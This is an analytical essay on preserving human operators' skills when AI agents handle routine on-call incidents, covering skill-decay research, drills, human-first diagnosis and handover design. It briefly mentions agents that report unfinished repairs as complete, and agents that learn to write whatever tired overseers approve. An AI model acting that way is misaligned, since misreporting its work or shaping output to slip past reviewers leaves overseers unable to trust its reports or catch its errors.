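The clearest case in which people don't have to handle surprises themselves is a system they can shut down safely and with little loss. If the software that recommends products in an online shop fails, the shop can turn it off and keep selling, so its engineers don't need to be able to repair it right away. The shutdown has to work without the agent, and someone has to recognise when to use it. Google's Red Button isn't enough on its own, because it stops the agents but doesn't end the outage.

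If a service has to keep running, the company needs an independent backup. A second copy of the same agent isn't independent, and another vendor's model on a different cloud is only partly so if the two models share blind spots. A simpler method may be better. The hospital that lost its computers for 67 hours kept track of patients with pre-printed armbands, which couldn't fail for the same reason as the network.

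Giving up a skill is also safer if mistakes are limited and reversible. Malik's agents save a device's settings before changing them, and can affect only a limited number of devices at once. These safeguards protect against a bad repair, but not against a surprise that began elsewhere and that the agent can't fix.

The Finnish accountants who lost their software could relearn the work over months because the bookkeeping wasn't urgent. A company that loses a lot of money every hour during an outage can't wait that long, but it might keep a few specialists or share them with other companies, much as the software industry relies on a few people who still know assembly. These specialists would have to be available at short notice, and there may not be enough of them if an outage hits many companies at once.

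Finally, the company needs evidence that the agent can handle surprises and will report when it has failed. A high success rate on routine incidents isn't enough. Programmers came to trust compilers partly because a given compiler normally produces the same output from the same code, so engineers can test the result before anyone depends on it. They can't test an agent's repairs this way when it is fixing a live service in conditions nobody has seen before.

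## Does practice without the agent keep people ready?

Once an agent does the daily work, a company that can't safely let its operators lose a skill needs another way to maintain it. The obvious way is for people to practise without the agent, on real or staged incidents. Bainbridge proposed both kinds of practice in 1983, along with a third remedy, for faults that can't be staged.

### Bainbridge's remedies

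She first suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, but operators might have welcomed it. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Where hands-on control isn't possible, she wanted operators to practise on simulators. How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the skill. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. Still pictures of a control panel are enough to practise diagnosing some faults, but operators who have to recognise a fault from changes over time need a simulator that shows those changes. That probably includes most on-call engineers, who often work from graphs of what the service did in the past hour.

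No simulator, however well engineered, can reproduce an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. A trainer can choose a rare event that the trainee doesn't know about, and the trainee then practises solving a problem with the information available. Bainbridge offered no evidence that these strategies carry over to faults the trainer hadn't thought of.

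### What a short refresher preserves

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) describes three experiments on refresher training, each with 80 engineering students. In the first week, the students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Starting it took 13 or more steps in a few minutes. In the second week, some students got a refresher of about half an hour. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help.

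Three groups each had a different kind of refresher. The first started the plant four times with the manual at hand. The second had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third put the steps in order on a computer, filled in gaps and looked for errors in a written procedure, without ever touching the controls.

| Start-up task | No refresher | Written exercises | One test | Four practice runs |
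|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 53% | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| Last steps depend on a reading | 67% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Two sequences at once | 64% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

*Average share of possible mistakes that students made in the third week.*

Across the three experiments, any refresher was better than none. Hands-on practice worked best, but the students who did it still got worse. They made 13% to 24% of the possible mistakes in their best attempt after the initial training, and 26% to 35% two weeks later.

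The comparison between practice and testing isn't quite fair, because one group had four attempts and the other had one. The advantage of doing a procedure over describing it is better supported. Frank and Kluge report that in their 2014 comparison of four refreshers, carrying out a procedure also preserved the skill better than answering questions about it. If the same is true of on-call work, an engineer gets more from repairing a staged outage than from talking through one.

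These experiments tested novices on a known procedure after a gap of weeks, so they don't show how often an experienced engineer needs a refresher. A broader review, *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), covers 58 studies of complex work in fields such as process control and the military, with an average gap of 17 weeks in the experiments. It similarly concludes that even a minor refresher helps, but none prevents decay completely.

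The reviewers also found no studies of refreshers for whole teams doing cognitively complex work. This gap matters for long outages because teams get worse as members' individual skills fade and as they lose the habit of coordinating with each other.

### When the emergency doesn't look like the drill

Remembering a procedure is little use to an operator who doesn't recognise that it applies. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly to every simulated emergency that occurred the way it does in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways.

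This is the strongest evidence for the objection that rehearsed scenarios become routine. The pilots knew how to respond to each emergency, and a company judging them by their usual drills would have found nothing wrong. Geven, an airline pilot, argued that drills don't give pilots practice at recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

Dutch researchers have since tested whether less predictable training would help. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft, a model largely unfamiliar to them. Over 14 short runs, about half an hour of flying, the pilots practised handling a failed engine or a failed rudder. Ten knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure repeatedly before moving to the next. For the other ten, the failures alternated, the details changed from run to run, and the pilots weren't told what would fail before the first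 run of each pair.

The second group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor might have thought their training was going badly. Both groups then took a test in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing in that state. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

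That's a large difference from half an hour of practice, even with groups this small. The researchers didn't assign pilots entirely at random. They moved three to balance the groups, but those three, two instructors and an experienced pilot, went into the group that did worse. The researchers ran the test soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

In a second test in the same experiment, the pilots faced a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to what they had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem, compared with 136 for the others, which is not a clear difference. Varied practice seems to have taught them how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which helped in a new situation involving uneven thrust, but it didn't make them noticeably better at surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, though, the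 test could have missed a modest benefit.

So the content of a drill matters as well as its unpredictability. The review of 58 studies similarly found that people who learned how the parts of a system interact could apply this knowledge in new situations. Beginners may need to make the basic steps automatic first. For an on-call team, this favours drills about how the service's parts depend on each other, such as what happens to the database when automatic scaling goes wrong.

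Some evidence supports general strategies too. EASA reports a simulator experiment in which airline pilots learned a technique for managing the startle of an unexpected event. Pilots who applied it were better at collecting information afterwards, and trainers could teach it in the limited time available. Another procedure has four steps: calm down, call out the basic readings, form a hypothesis, then make a plan. An engineer could use those steps in almost any outage, but would still need to know enough about the service to form a good hypothesis.

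### What nuclear plants and airlines do

Nuclear operators practise a great deal, and US law sets much of the amount. The *Licenses* subpart of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires operators of power reactors to complete a retraining programme at least every 24 months, sit a written examination, and pass an operating test every year. In the standard programme, they must rehearse reactor start-up, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, and a fault in an automatic control system that affects the reactor at least every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they don't get to do at the plant. A company can also ask the regulator to approve a programme based on its own analysis of what operators need.

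Under the rules, drills can't fully replace ordinary work. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Someone who falls short can return only after 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant. A separate rule, the *Training, examination, and proficiency program* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires an examination at least every 24 months but lets each plant propose how much shift work its operators need.

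This practice takes a lot of time. Reactor operators at Southern Nuclear, an American power company, spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work (Southern Nuclear, 2021). If the on-call team did the same, one of its six engineers would always be in training. But an engineer can drop a drill when a real outage begins, so training time also gives the team spare capacity.

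Nobody can easily measure how much safer this training makes nuclear plants, because all US operators must do it, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. The rules are better evidence of what regulators think readiness requires when a failure could be catastrophic.

Airlines work with looser guidance on hand-flying. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and suggests switching off different combinations of the automation. The FAA's reason, quoted in Niles's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, is that too little hand-flying may leave pilots unready when a situation requires "immediate manual control". A working paper at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, likewise says that airlines' policies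 should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights.

Periodic hand-flying is close to Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift. It's also fairly safe, because pilots can choose good weather and reconnect the autopilot if they get busy. Recent practice predicted flying precision better than total experience did, which suggests that hand-flying works, at least for handling the controls. But "periodically" could mean once a week or once a year. Some pilots also avoid hand-flying because it can trigger alerts in the monitoring software, so airlines have to make sure that pilots don't look worse for practising.

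### Staged outages in software

Software companies have their own forms of practice. In a game day, a team responds to an outage that colleagues have staged. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break part of a system, sometimes the live one, to see whether the rest keeps working. The practitioners in InfoQ's report think companies may need more of all three as AI takes over routine incidents. But they don't say how often to run them, and they cite no measurements of whether engineers who do these exercises handle real surprises better.

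Engineers may also learn nothing from an exercise that tests the system. If someone breaks a server while the agent is running, the agent will probably repair it, and the company will learn only that its agent works. The American lender's disaster-recovery drill is cheaper now that it takes just one engineer to start, but several people used to watch the drill and could learn from it. For engineers to learn from an exercise, the agent has to be off or limited to monitoring.

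Planting mistakes in the agent's own work might also keep engineers alert, but Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to increase a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Her objection is weaker for agents that often report unfinished repairs as complete, since some distrust of them is justified. Still, a company can avoid the problem by planting mistakes only in exercises and telling engineers afterwards which ones were planted.

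The faults needn't be expensive to produce. In one test of AI agents, researchers planted faults in a working business application under simulated customer traffic, and engineers could practise on a test copy in the same way. They could also use an agent's log, looking at the data the agent had when an alert arrived, writing down their diagnosis, and then comparing it with what the agent found. The log would provide plenty of variety at little cost, though working from it is closer to the written exercises in Frank and Kluge's experiments than to hands-on practice.

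### Who pays for practice on real cases

Staged outages harm nobody if they stay on a test copy of the system. But an operator who switches off a good AI to practise on real work may give the next patient or customer worse service.

In medicine, practicing without AI can put patients at substantial risk. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points, as earlier trials suggest, then for every 100 colonoscopies a doctor does without it, about eight patients have an adenoma that the doctor misses but would have found with it. Those patients bear the risk, while the benefit goes to people treated when the AI is unavailable. This is hard to justify to a patient who could have had the AI and wasn't asked about going without it.

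Patients also seem to lose the most from unaided practice when it is done by the doctors who have the most to learn. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found polyps about as often with AI as without it, so their patients would lose little from unaided practice. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI. A hospital might therefore want new doctors to do more of their unaided practice on simulators, and experienced doctors to do more of theirs on patients.

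The stakes are lower for most online services, and a rough calculation can show whether unaided practice is worth it. Suppose the on-call team switches its agent off for one week in every six. Of the 108 incidents a year that the agent would have closed, 18 then go to the engineers. If, as assumed earlier, the engineers mishandle 1% of routine incidents and the agent 0.2%, the practice weeks add about one mishandled incident every seven years. If lack of practice has raised the engineers' rate to 3%, they add one every two years.

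Any benefit would come from better handling of the three surprises a year, each of which does five times as much harm if the engineers mishandle it. The weeks without the agent would prevent as much harm as they cause if they cut the share of surprises that engineers mishandle by one percentage point, or by a little over three points if engineers mishandle 3% of routine incidents. Either would be a small improvement, since out-of-practice engineers mishandled 30% of surprises in that example. However, the calculation leaves out slower repairs and lost sleep, and nobody has measured how much a few routine incidents would improve anyone's handling of a surprise.

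The team can reduce the harm by letting the agent keep watching during those weeks without showing its conclusions. The agent can then step in if the engineer hasn't contained the problem within, say, 20 minutes. The team can also choose weeks when few customers depend on the service. But if the agent always steps in quickly, or the weeks are always quiet, the engineers will practice only on easy incidents.

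### A practice schedule for the on-call team

The made-up on-call team of six could combine three kinds of practice:

- The agent is off for one week in every six.
- Once a month, one engineer plants a fault in a test copy of the service, and three others have two hours to find and fix it. They don't know what it is. Preparing and running the drill takes six hours.
- Twice a year, someone from another team stages a four-hour outage for all six, with a change of shift in the middle so that they practise handing over.

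Suppose that a routine incident takes an engineer two hours, including the follow-up.

| Practice | Added cases per engineer each year | Added hours per engineer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without the agent | 3 | 6 |
| Monthly drills | 6 | 24 (half responding, half preparing) |
| Exercises for the whole team | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 38 |

Including the two incidents a year that the agent still passes on, each engineer now handles 13 cases a year, down from 20 before the agent. But more of them are surprises. An engineer used to meet one surprise every two years and now meets eight staged ones every year. If staged surprises are good practice for real ones, the team could end up better prepared than it was before the agent.

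The objection that drills take too much time has some merit here. The agent saves each engineer 18 routine incidents a year, or 36 hours, but the practice takes 38. The company therefore saves no time overall, although its engineers spend those hours in the daytime instead of at night. A service with ten times as many incidents would save 360 hours per engineer, and its drills would take no longer. The burden is therefore heaviest for teams whose systems rarely fail, as Bainbridge expected.

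Thirty-eight hours is about 2% of a working year, far below the sixth that Southern Nuclear's operators spend in training. No study shows whether 2% is enough for an on-call team. The company could get some evidence by recording how long engineers take to diagnose the planted faults and how often they get them wrong. If results get worse over a year, the team needs more or different practice, but better results may only mean that the engineers have learned what sort of faults their colleagues like to plant.

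To prevent that, the team could borrow faults from outages at other companies, or ask an agent to invent some. It could also change who works with whom. The review of skill decay describes an experiment in which trainers kept disrupting some teams' usual ways of coordinating, and those teams performed best after a period without practice. A drill in which the usual leader is unavailable, or the chat system is down, would disrupt coordination in a similar way.

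The schedule would be hard to keep up if the company cut the team to three. One engineer would have to plant the fault, so the other two could not practise the three-person response that a long surprise requires. Each engineer would also have to prepare twice as many drills, even though they had other projects to finish and the agent seemed to be working well.

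## How can daily work be divided so that people keep adjusting?

A busy team can easily drop its drills, so a company might also have people keep making some adjustments in their ordinary work. To do that, it has to decide which parts of a real incident to give to the agent and which to an engineer.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody decides how to divide the work. It followed radiotherapy staff after their hospital introduced RadPlan, an AI that drafts treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one planner, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning without the AI. This evidence is mostly staff members' own accounts, and only a couple of them tried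 planning from scratch in a workshop. Still, the hospital's figures couldn't have revealed a loss of skill, because they measured work done with the AI.

Some staff found their own remedies. One made a plan every week without using RadPlan. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee.

### Diagnosing before the agent's answer appears

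The coffee bet is a low-effort version of human-first diagnosis. In on-call work, the agent would investigate an alert but hide its conclusion until an engineer had looked at the same data and written down the likely cause and a proposed fix. The engineer would then compare both with the agent's. This protects expertise, because engineers have to use what they know and then find out whether they were right. It also protects judgment, because they can't just adopt the agent's view, as the nurses did with wrong predictions.

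The best-known experiment on this is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These are forms of "cognitive forcing", designs that push people to think before they accept an answer.

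| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs helped people resist wrong AI suggestions, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

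Forcing barely changed accuracy across all questions, so it must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. If the AI had been wrong less than about a fifth of the time, forcing would probably have lowered overall accuracy. A company with a good agent should therefore use human-first diagnosis mainly to maintain skill, and expect somewhat worse results on today's incidents. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether it maintains skill. The school trial in which hints did less harm than full answers is better evidence that it does, though still indirect.

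People may also resist forcing designs. Participants found them more complex but wanted to use them only slightly less (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. The study showed more clearly that people who liked or trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the interface its engineers say they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects them least. The benefit of forcing designs was also less consistent among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

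Many agents present a plan before they act, so an engineer could question the plan instead of diagnosing the problem from scratch. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, though users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have been worse.

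A question about assumptions takes less time than a full diagnosis but gives the engineer less practice. Neither helps much if the agent closes the incident before anyone sees it.

### Handing tasks back at intervals

A company can also return a whole task to people for a while and then automate it again. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. During the first 40 minutes, they missed most failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Returning the task only to people who were monitoring the automation poorly also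 worked.

In a later experiment, reported in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave some of 54 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control. These students detected more faults during those periods but not afterwards. Five minutes may be too short to produce a lasting benefit, or the study, with nine students in each condition, may have been too small to detect one.

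Both experiments measured attention within a few hours of work. They provide some evidence that hand-back can keep operators alert, but none that it preserves diagnostic skill over months. Each time control changes hands, there is also a risk that someone loses track of what is happening. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) describes this risk as the reason that cycling between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy.

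An on-call team can reduce that problem by having the agent hand back whole incidents, so that control doesn't change partway through. The team can also adjust how many it hands back to suit the engineers' workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes automation that takes on more when operators are busy and less when things are quiet, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. An agent could likewise handle every incident in a busy week and leave more to the engineers in a quiet one.

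### Routing cases to people who are learning

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that the system assigning work should also track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond it. Handing incidents back at random would give a newcomer some that are far too hard and others that teach nothing. The agent at first works alongside junior staff and supplies templates, then withdraws this help as they improve. For example, a new engineer might start with a list of graphs to check, then get only the alert, and later lead an incident that involves two services.

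This is the most direct remedy for never-skilling, but Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment testing it. The idea is plausible because customer-service staff did learn from an AI's suggestions, though nobody withdrew those suggestions in planned steps.

People often can't tell how hard an incident is until they know its cause. An agent could diagnose each incident first and assign it by difficulty, without showing the newcomer the diagnosis. But the agent may mistake a surprise for a simple fault and give it to the newcomer, so a senior engineer has to be available, which uses some of the time the agent saved. The system would also build a detailed record of each person's weaknesses, and staff may reasonably worry about who else will see it.

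Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving experienced staff work that the agent would otherwise do. They also suggest asking experts to explain their decisions or list how those decisions might fail, which takes longer but makes it harder to approve work without thinking.

### Handing over while the agent is still coping

Choosing the right person won't help much if the handover comes too late. Under an early-handover rule, the agent calls an engineer when it is doing much more work than usual, even if customers haven't noticed anything. In the example of the leaking servers, a rule that triggered when restarts took up 10% of the time would alert engineers in week five, four weeks before the service failed.

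This gives engineers extra time and also helps their judgment. An engineer could study the service while the agent keeps it running, and then take over gradually, much as Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to get a feel for the plant.

Some of the technology for this already exists. Tomašev and colleagues describe A2A, a standard that lets one agent send another live updates such as "task blocked" or "resource warning". They propose adding saved snapshots of unfinished work, so that someone else can take over without starting again. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that agents at Google already write handover documents for engineers who share an incident.

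However, a handover document can undermine human-first diagnosis if it starts with the agent's theory. A better document would list the symptoms and everything the agent has changed, and keep the suggested cause on a separate page. Engineers need to know about the changes immediately because they might otherwise undo a fix that is keeping the service running.

No experiment has tested having on-call agents hand over to operators early. The argument for it rests mainly on accidents in which automation gave up control late and abruptly. The drawback is more interruptions, many of them for faults the agent would have fixed anyway.

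### Keeping the saved time in reserve

All these arrangements require spare time, and companies tend to fill saved time with more work. Staff at the radiotherapy hospital wanted to use some of the saved time for manual practice and peer review. When one doctor called for practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another doctor did one manual session a week and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI.

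A formal staffing rule would be more reliable than individual workarounds. The company could set the team's size by the longest incident it expects to handle, not by the average number of incidents. In the earlier example of a long surprise that needs three engineers, a team of three was short-handed 39% of the time. On the same assumptions, a team of four would be short-handed 11% of the time, and a team of five about 3%. A company willing to be short-handed 5% of the time could move only one of its six engineers to other work.

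The engineers in reserve can run drills, repair the causes of repeated faults, or train newcomers, as long as they can stop immediately and have no deadlines that would make them reluctant to help. This rule protects slack directly, but it protects expertise only if the engineers spend some of that time practicing. Its cost is their salaries. No study has compared teams with and without such a rule.

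### A wider inventory, and its critics

Mitchell and colleagues collect these and other measures into six groups. Their inventory is about supervising agents in general, and the evidence for the measures is uneven.

| Group | Measures | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Decide before seeing the answer, choose when to see it, answer questions about assumptions, confirm risky actions | Experiments on overreliance for the first three, but not with operators |
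| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone, review related actions together, automate simple checks | Mainly design proposals |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times and disagreements, plant known errors, audit past decisions | Research on planted errors in airport baggage screening, but little on agents |
| Training and exercises | Work without AI, learn which errors to expect, notice one's own fatigue | Experiments on refresher practice, but little on the rest |
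| Workload and scheduling | Take breaks, work in shifts, rotate between assisted and unassisted work | Research on rest and attention, and mixed results on hand-back |
| Role design | Choose qualified overseers, separate them from those who benefit from approval, drop output targets | Mainly proposals |

They label two monitoring measures as their own new proposals. One checks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. The second comes from a worry that companies will train agents on tired people's approvals, and so teach the agents to produce whatever tired people approve.

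Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, partly because breaks and audits still work when an overseer's judgment is failing. Their advice is sensible, but the experiment on AI plans suggests that adding prompts doesn't always help.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections, including that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They are right about the difference between search engines and agents, but their evidence on the size of the harm, which includes personal accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, is weak. The colonoscopy research is consistent with a modest loss, as the critics claim.

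Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The reply, which seems right to me, is that people need skill and attention to use an explanation, and that no interface can make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. The redesigned interface supports this, since it barely improved people's accuracy at catching an agent's errors.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, but that response may soon be outdated. A longer-lasting reply is that even an agent that does exactly what its operators want can be offline during an outage.

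### How to tell whether people are losing capacity

A company needs to measure what its engineers can do without the agent, ideally starting before the agent is introduced. Battu suggests measuring how long people take to diagnose an unfamiliar failure and how well they perform unaided when the work changes.

Diagnosis times from ordinary incidents are easy to collect but vary a lot. If about two thirds of incidents take between half and twice the typical time, a team that compared 36 unaided cases this year with 36 last year could reliably detect only a slowdown of about 60% or more. For one engineer with six cases a year, even a doubling could be due to chance. Times can also rise because the agent has taken the easier incidents, so the company has to compare cases of similar difficulty. It should also count wrong diagnoses, since a fast diagnosis may be wrong.

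It is simpler to track how hands-on cases are spread across engineers. If six engineers handle 48 incidents a year, the average is eight, but two enthusiasts might handle 20 each, leaving the other four with two each. The company should look at the lowest figure as well as the average. It should also count only cases in which the engineer had to find the cause.

An unfamiliar drill comes closest to testing how engineers handle surprises. The company can record how long engineers take to realise that the usual explanation doesn't fit, how many alternatives they consider, and whether they call for help in time. Using a different drill each year makes the results harder to compare, so several teams could try the same drill, including a team that uses agents less.

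Review speed and approval rates are poor measures of how carefully people review an agent's work. An engineer can approve a fix quickly out of carelessness or because they have the expertise to recognise that it is good. Approval rates are also ambiguous. Suppose an agent improves from 90% correct proposals to 98%. A careful engineer's approval rate should also rise from 90% to 98%, while a careless engineer would approve nearly everything both before and after the improvement. A rising approval rate could therefore reflect either a better agent or growing carelessness.

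These figures become even less reliable if managers reward people based on them. An engineer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the page open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the risk that a company will use the data to judge individual performance. The figures may be safer if people use them privately, as a reminder to pay attention. One doctor at the radiotherapy hospital reviewed a case without AI whenever they had approved three in a row without much thought. Planted errors are a better test of attention because the company knows the right answer, but they don't show whether someone could diagnose a real fault unaided.

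### Which of the 108 incidents go back to people

The hypothetical on-call team can now choose which incidents to take back from its agent. It picks those in which someone has to find the cause and the service can safely wait. Suppose the agent's log shows the following mix of incidents.

| Kind of incident | Number a year | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault with a known fix | 60 | The agent |
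| Unclear cause, customers already affected | 12 | The agent |
| Unclear cause, can wait, daytime | 24 | An engineer, who diagnoses first |
| Unclear cause, can wait, night | 12 | The agent applies a temporary fix, and an engineer diagnoses the cause in the morning |

The agent keeps the 60 known faults because engineers learn little from them. If one starts recurring more often, however, the agent hands it to an engineer under the early-handover rule, since the known fix may be masking a new problem. The agent also keeps the 12 incidents that are already hurting customers, because giving engineers practice doesn't justify making customers wait.

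The engineers handle the other 36, or six each. With the two that the agent already passes on, each engineer handles eight incidents a year, up from two but well below the original 20. The team now handles 15 routine incidents for every surprise, compared with 39 before the agent and three under full automation.

If the 36 went to whoever was on duty, at least one of the six engineers would by chance get two or fewer in about one year in four. The team therefore assigns them deliberately. If two of the engineers are new, they might get nine each, starting with easier ones, while the other four get four or five each.

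For each daytime incident, the engineer has 20 minutes before the agent reveals its diagnosis and, if necessary, takes over. Across 24 incidents, the delay adds up to at most eight hours a year. The service has less spare capacity than usual during that time, but customers shouldn't notice. If the agent wrongly judges that one in ten of these incidents can wait, customers could face up to 48 minutes of extra disruption a year. At night there is no delay in restoring the service, but the underlying fault remains until morning, so the agent has to keep monitoring it.

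Engineers may also make more mistakes than the agent. At the error rates assumed earlier (1% for engineers and 0.2% for the agent), returning 36 incidents a year to engineers adds about one mishandled incident every three and a half years. To offset that harm, the practice would have to reduce the share of surprises that engineers mishandle by about two percentage points. If lack of practice has raised their error rate on routine incidents to 3%, the reduction would have to be nearly seven points.

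At two hours per incident, the returned work takes each engineer 12 of the 36 hours a year that the agent had saved. This work can replace the weeks without the agent, but not the drills, because ordinary incidents rarely include enough surprises. The monthly drills and twice-yearly team exercises take another 32 hours, which brings the total to 44, eight more than the agent saved. A small team that does both the returned work and the drills therefore can't count on the agent to save any labour.
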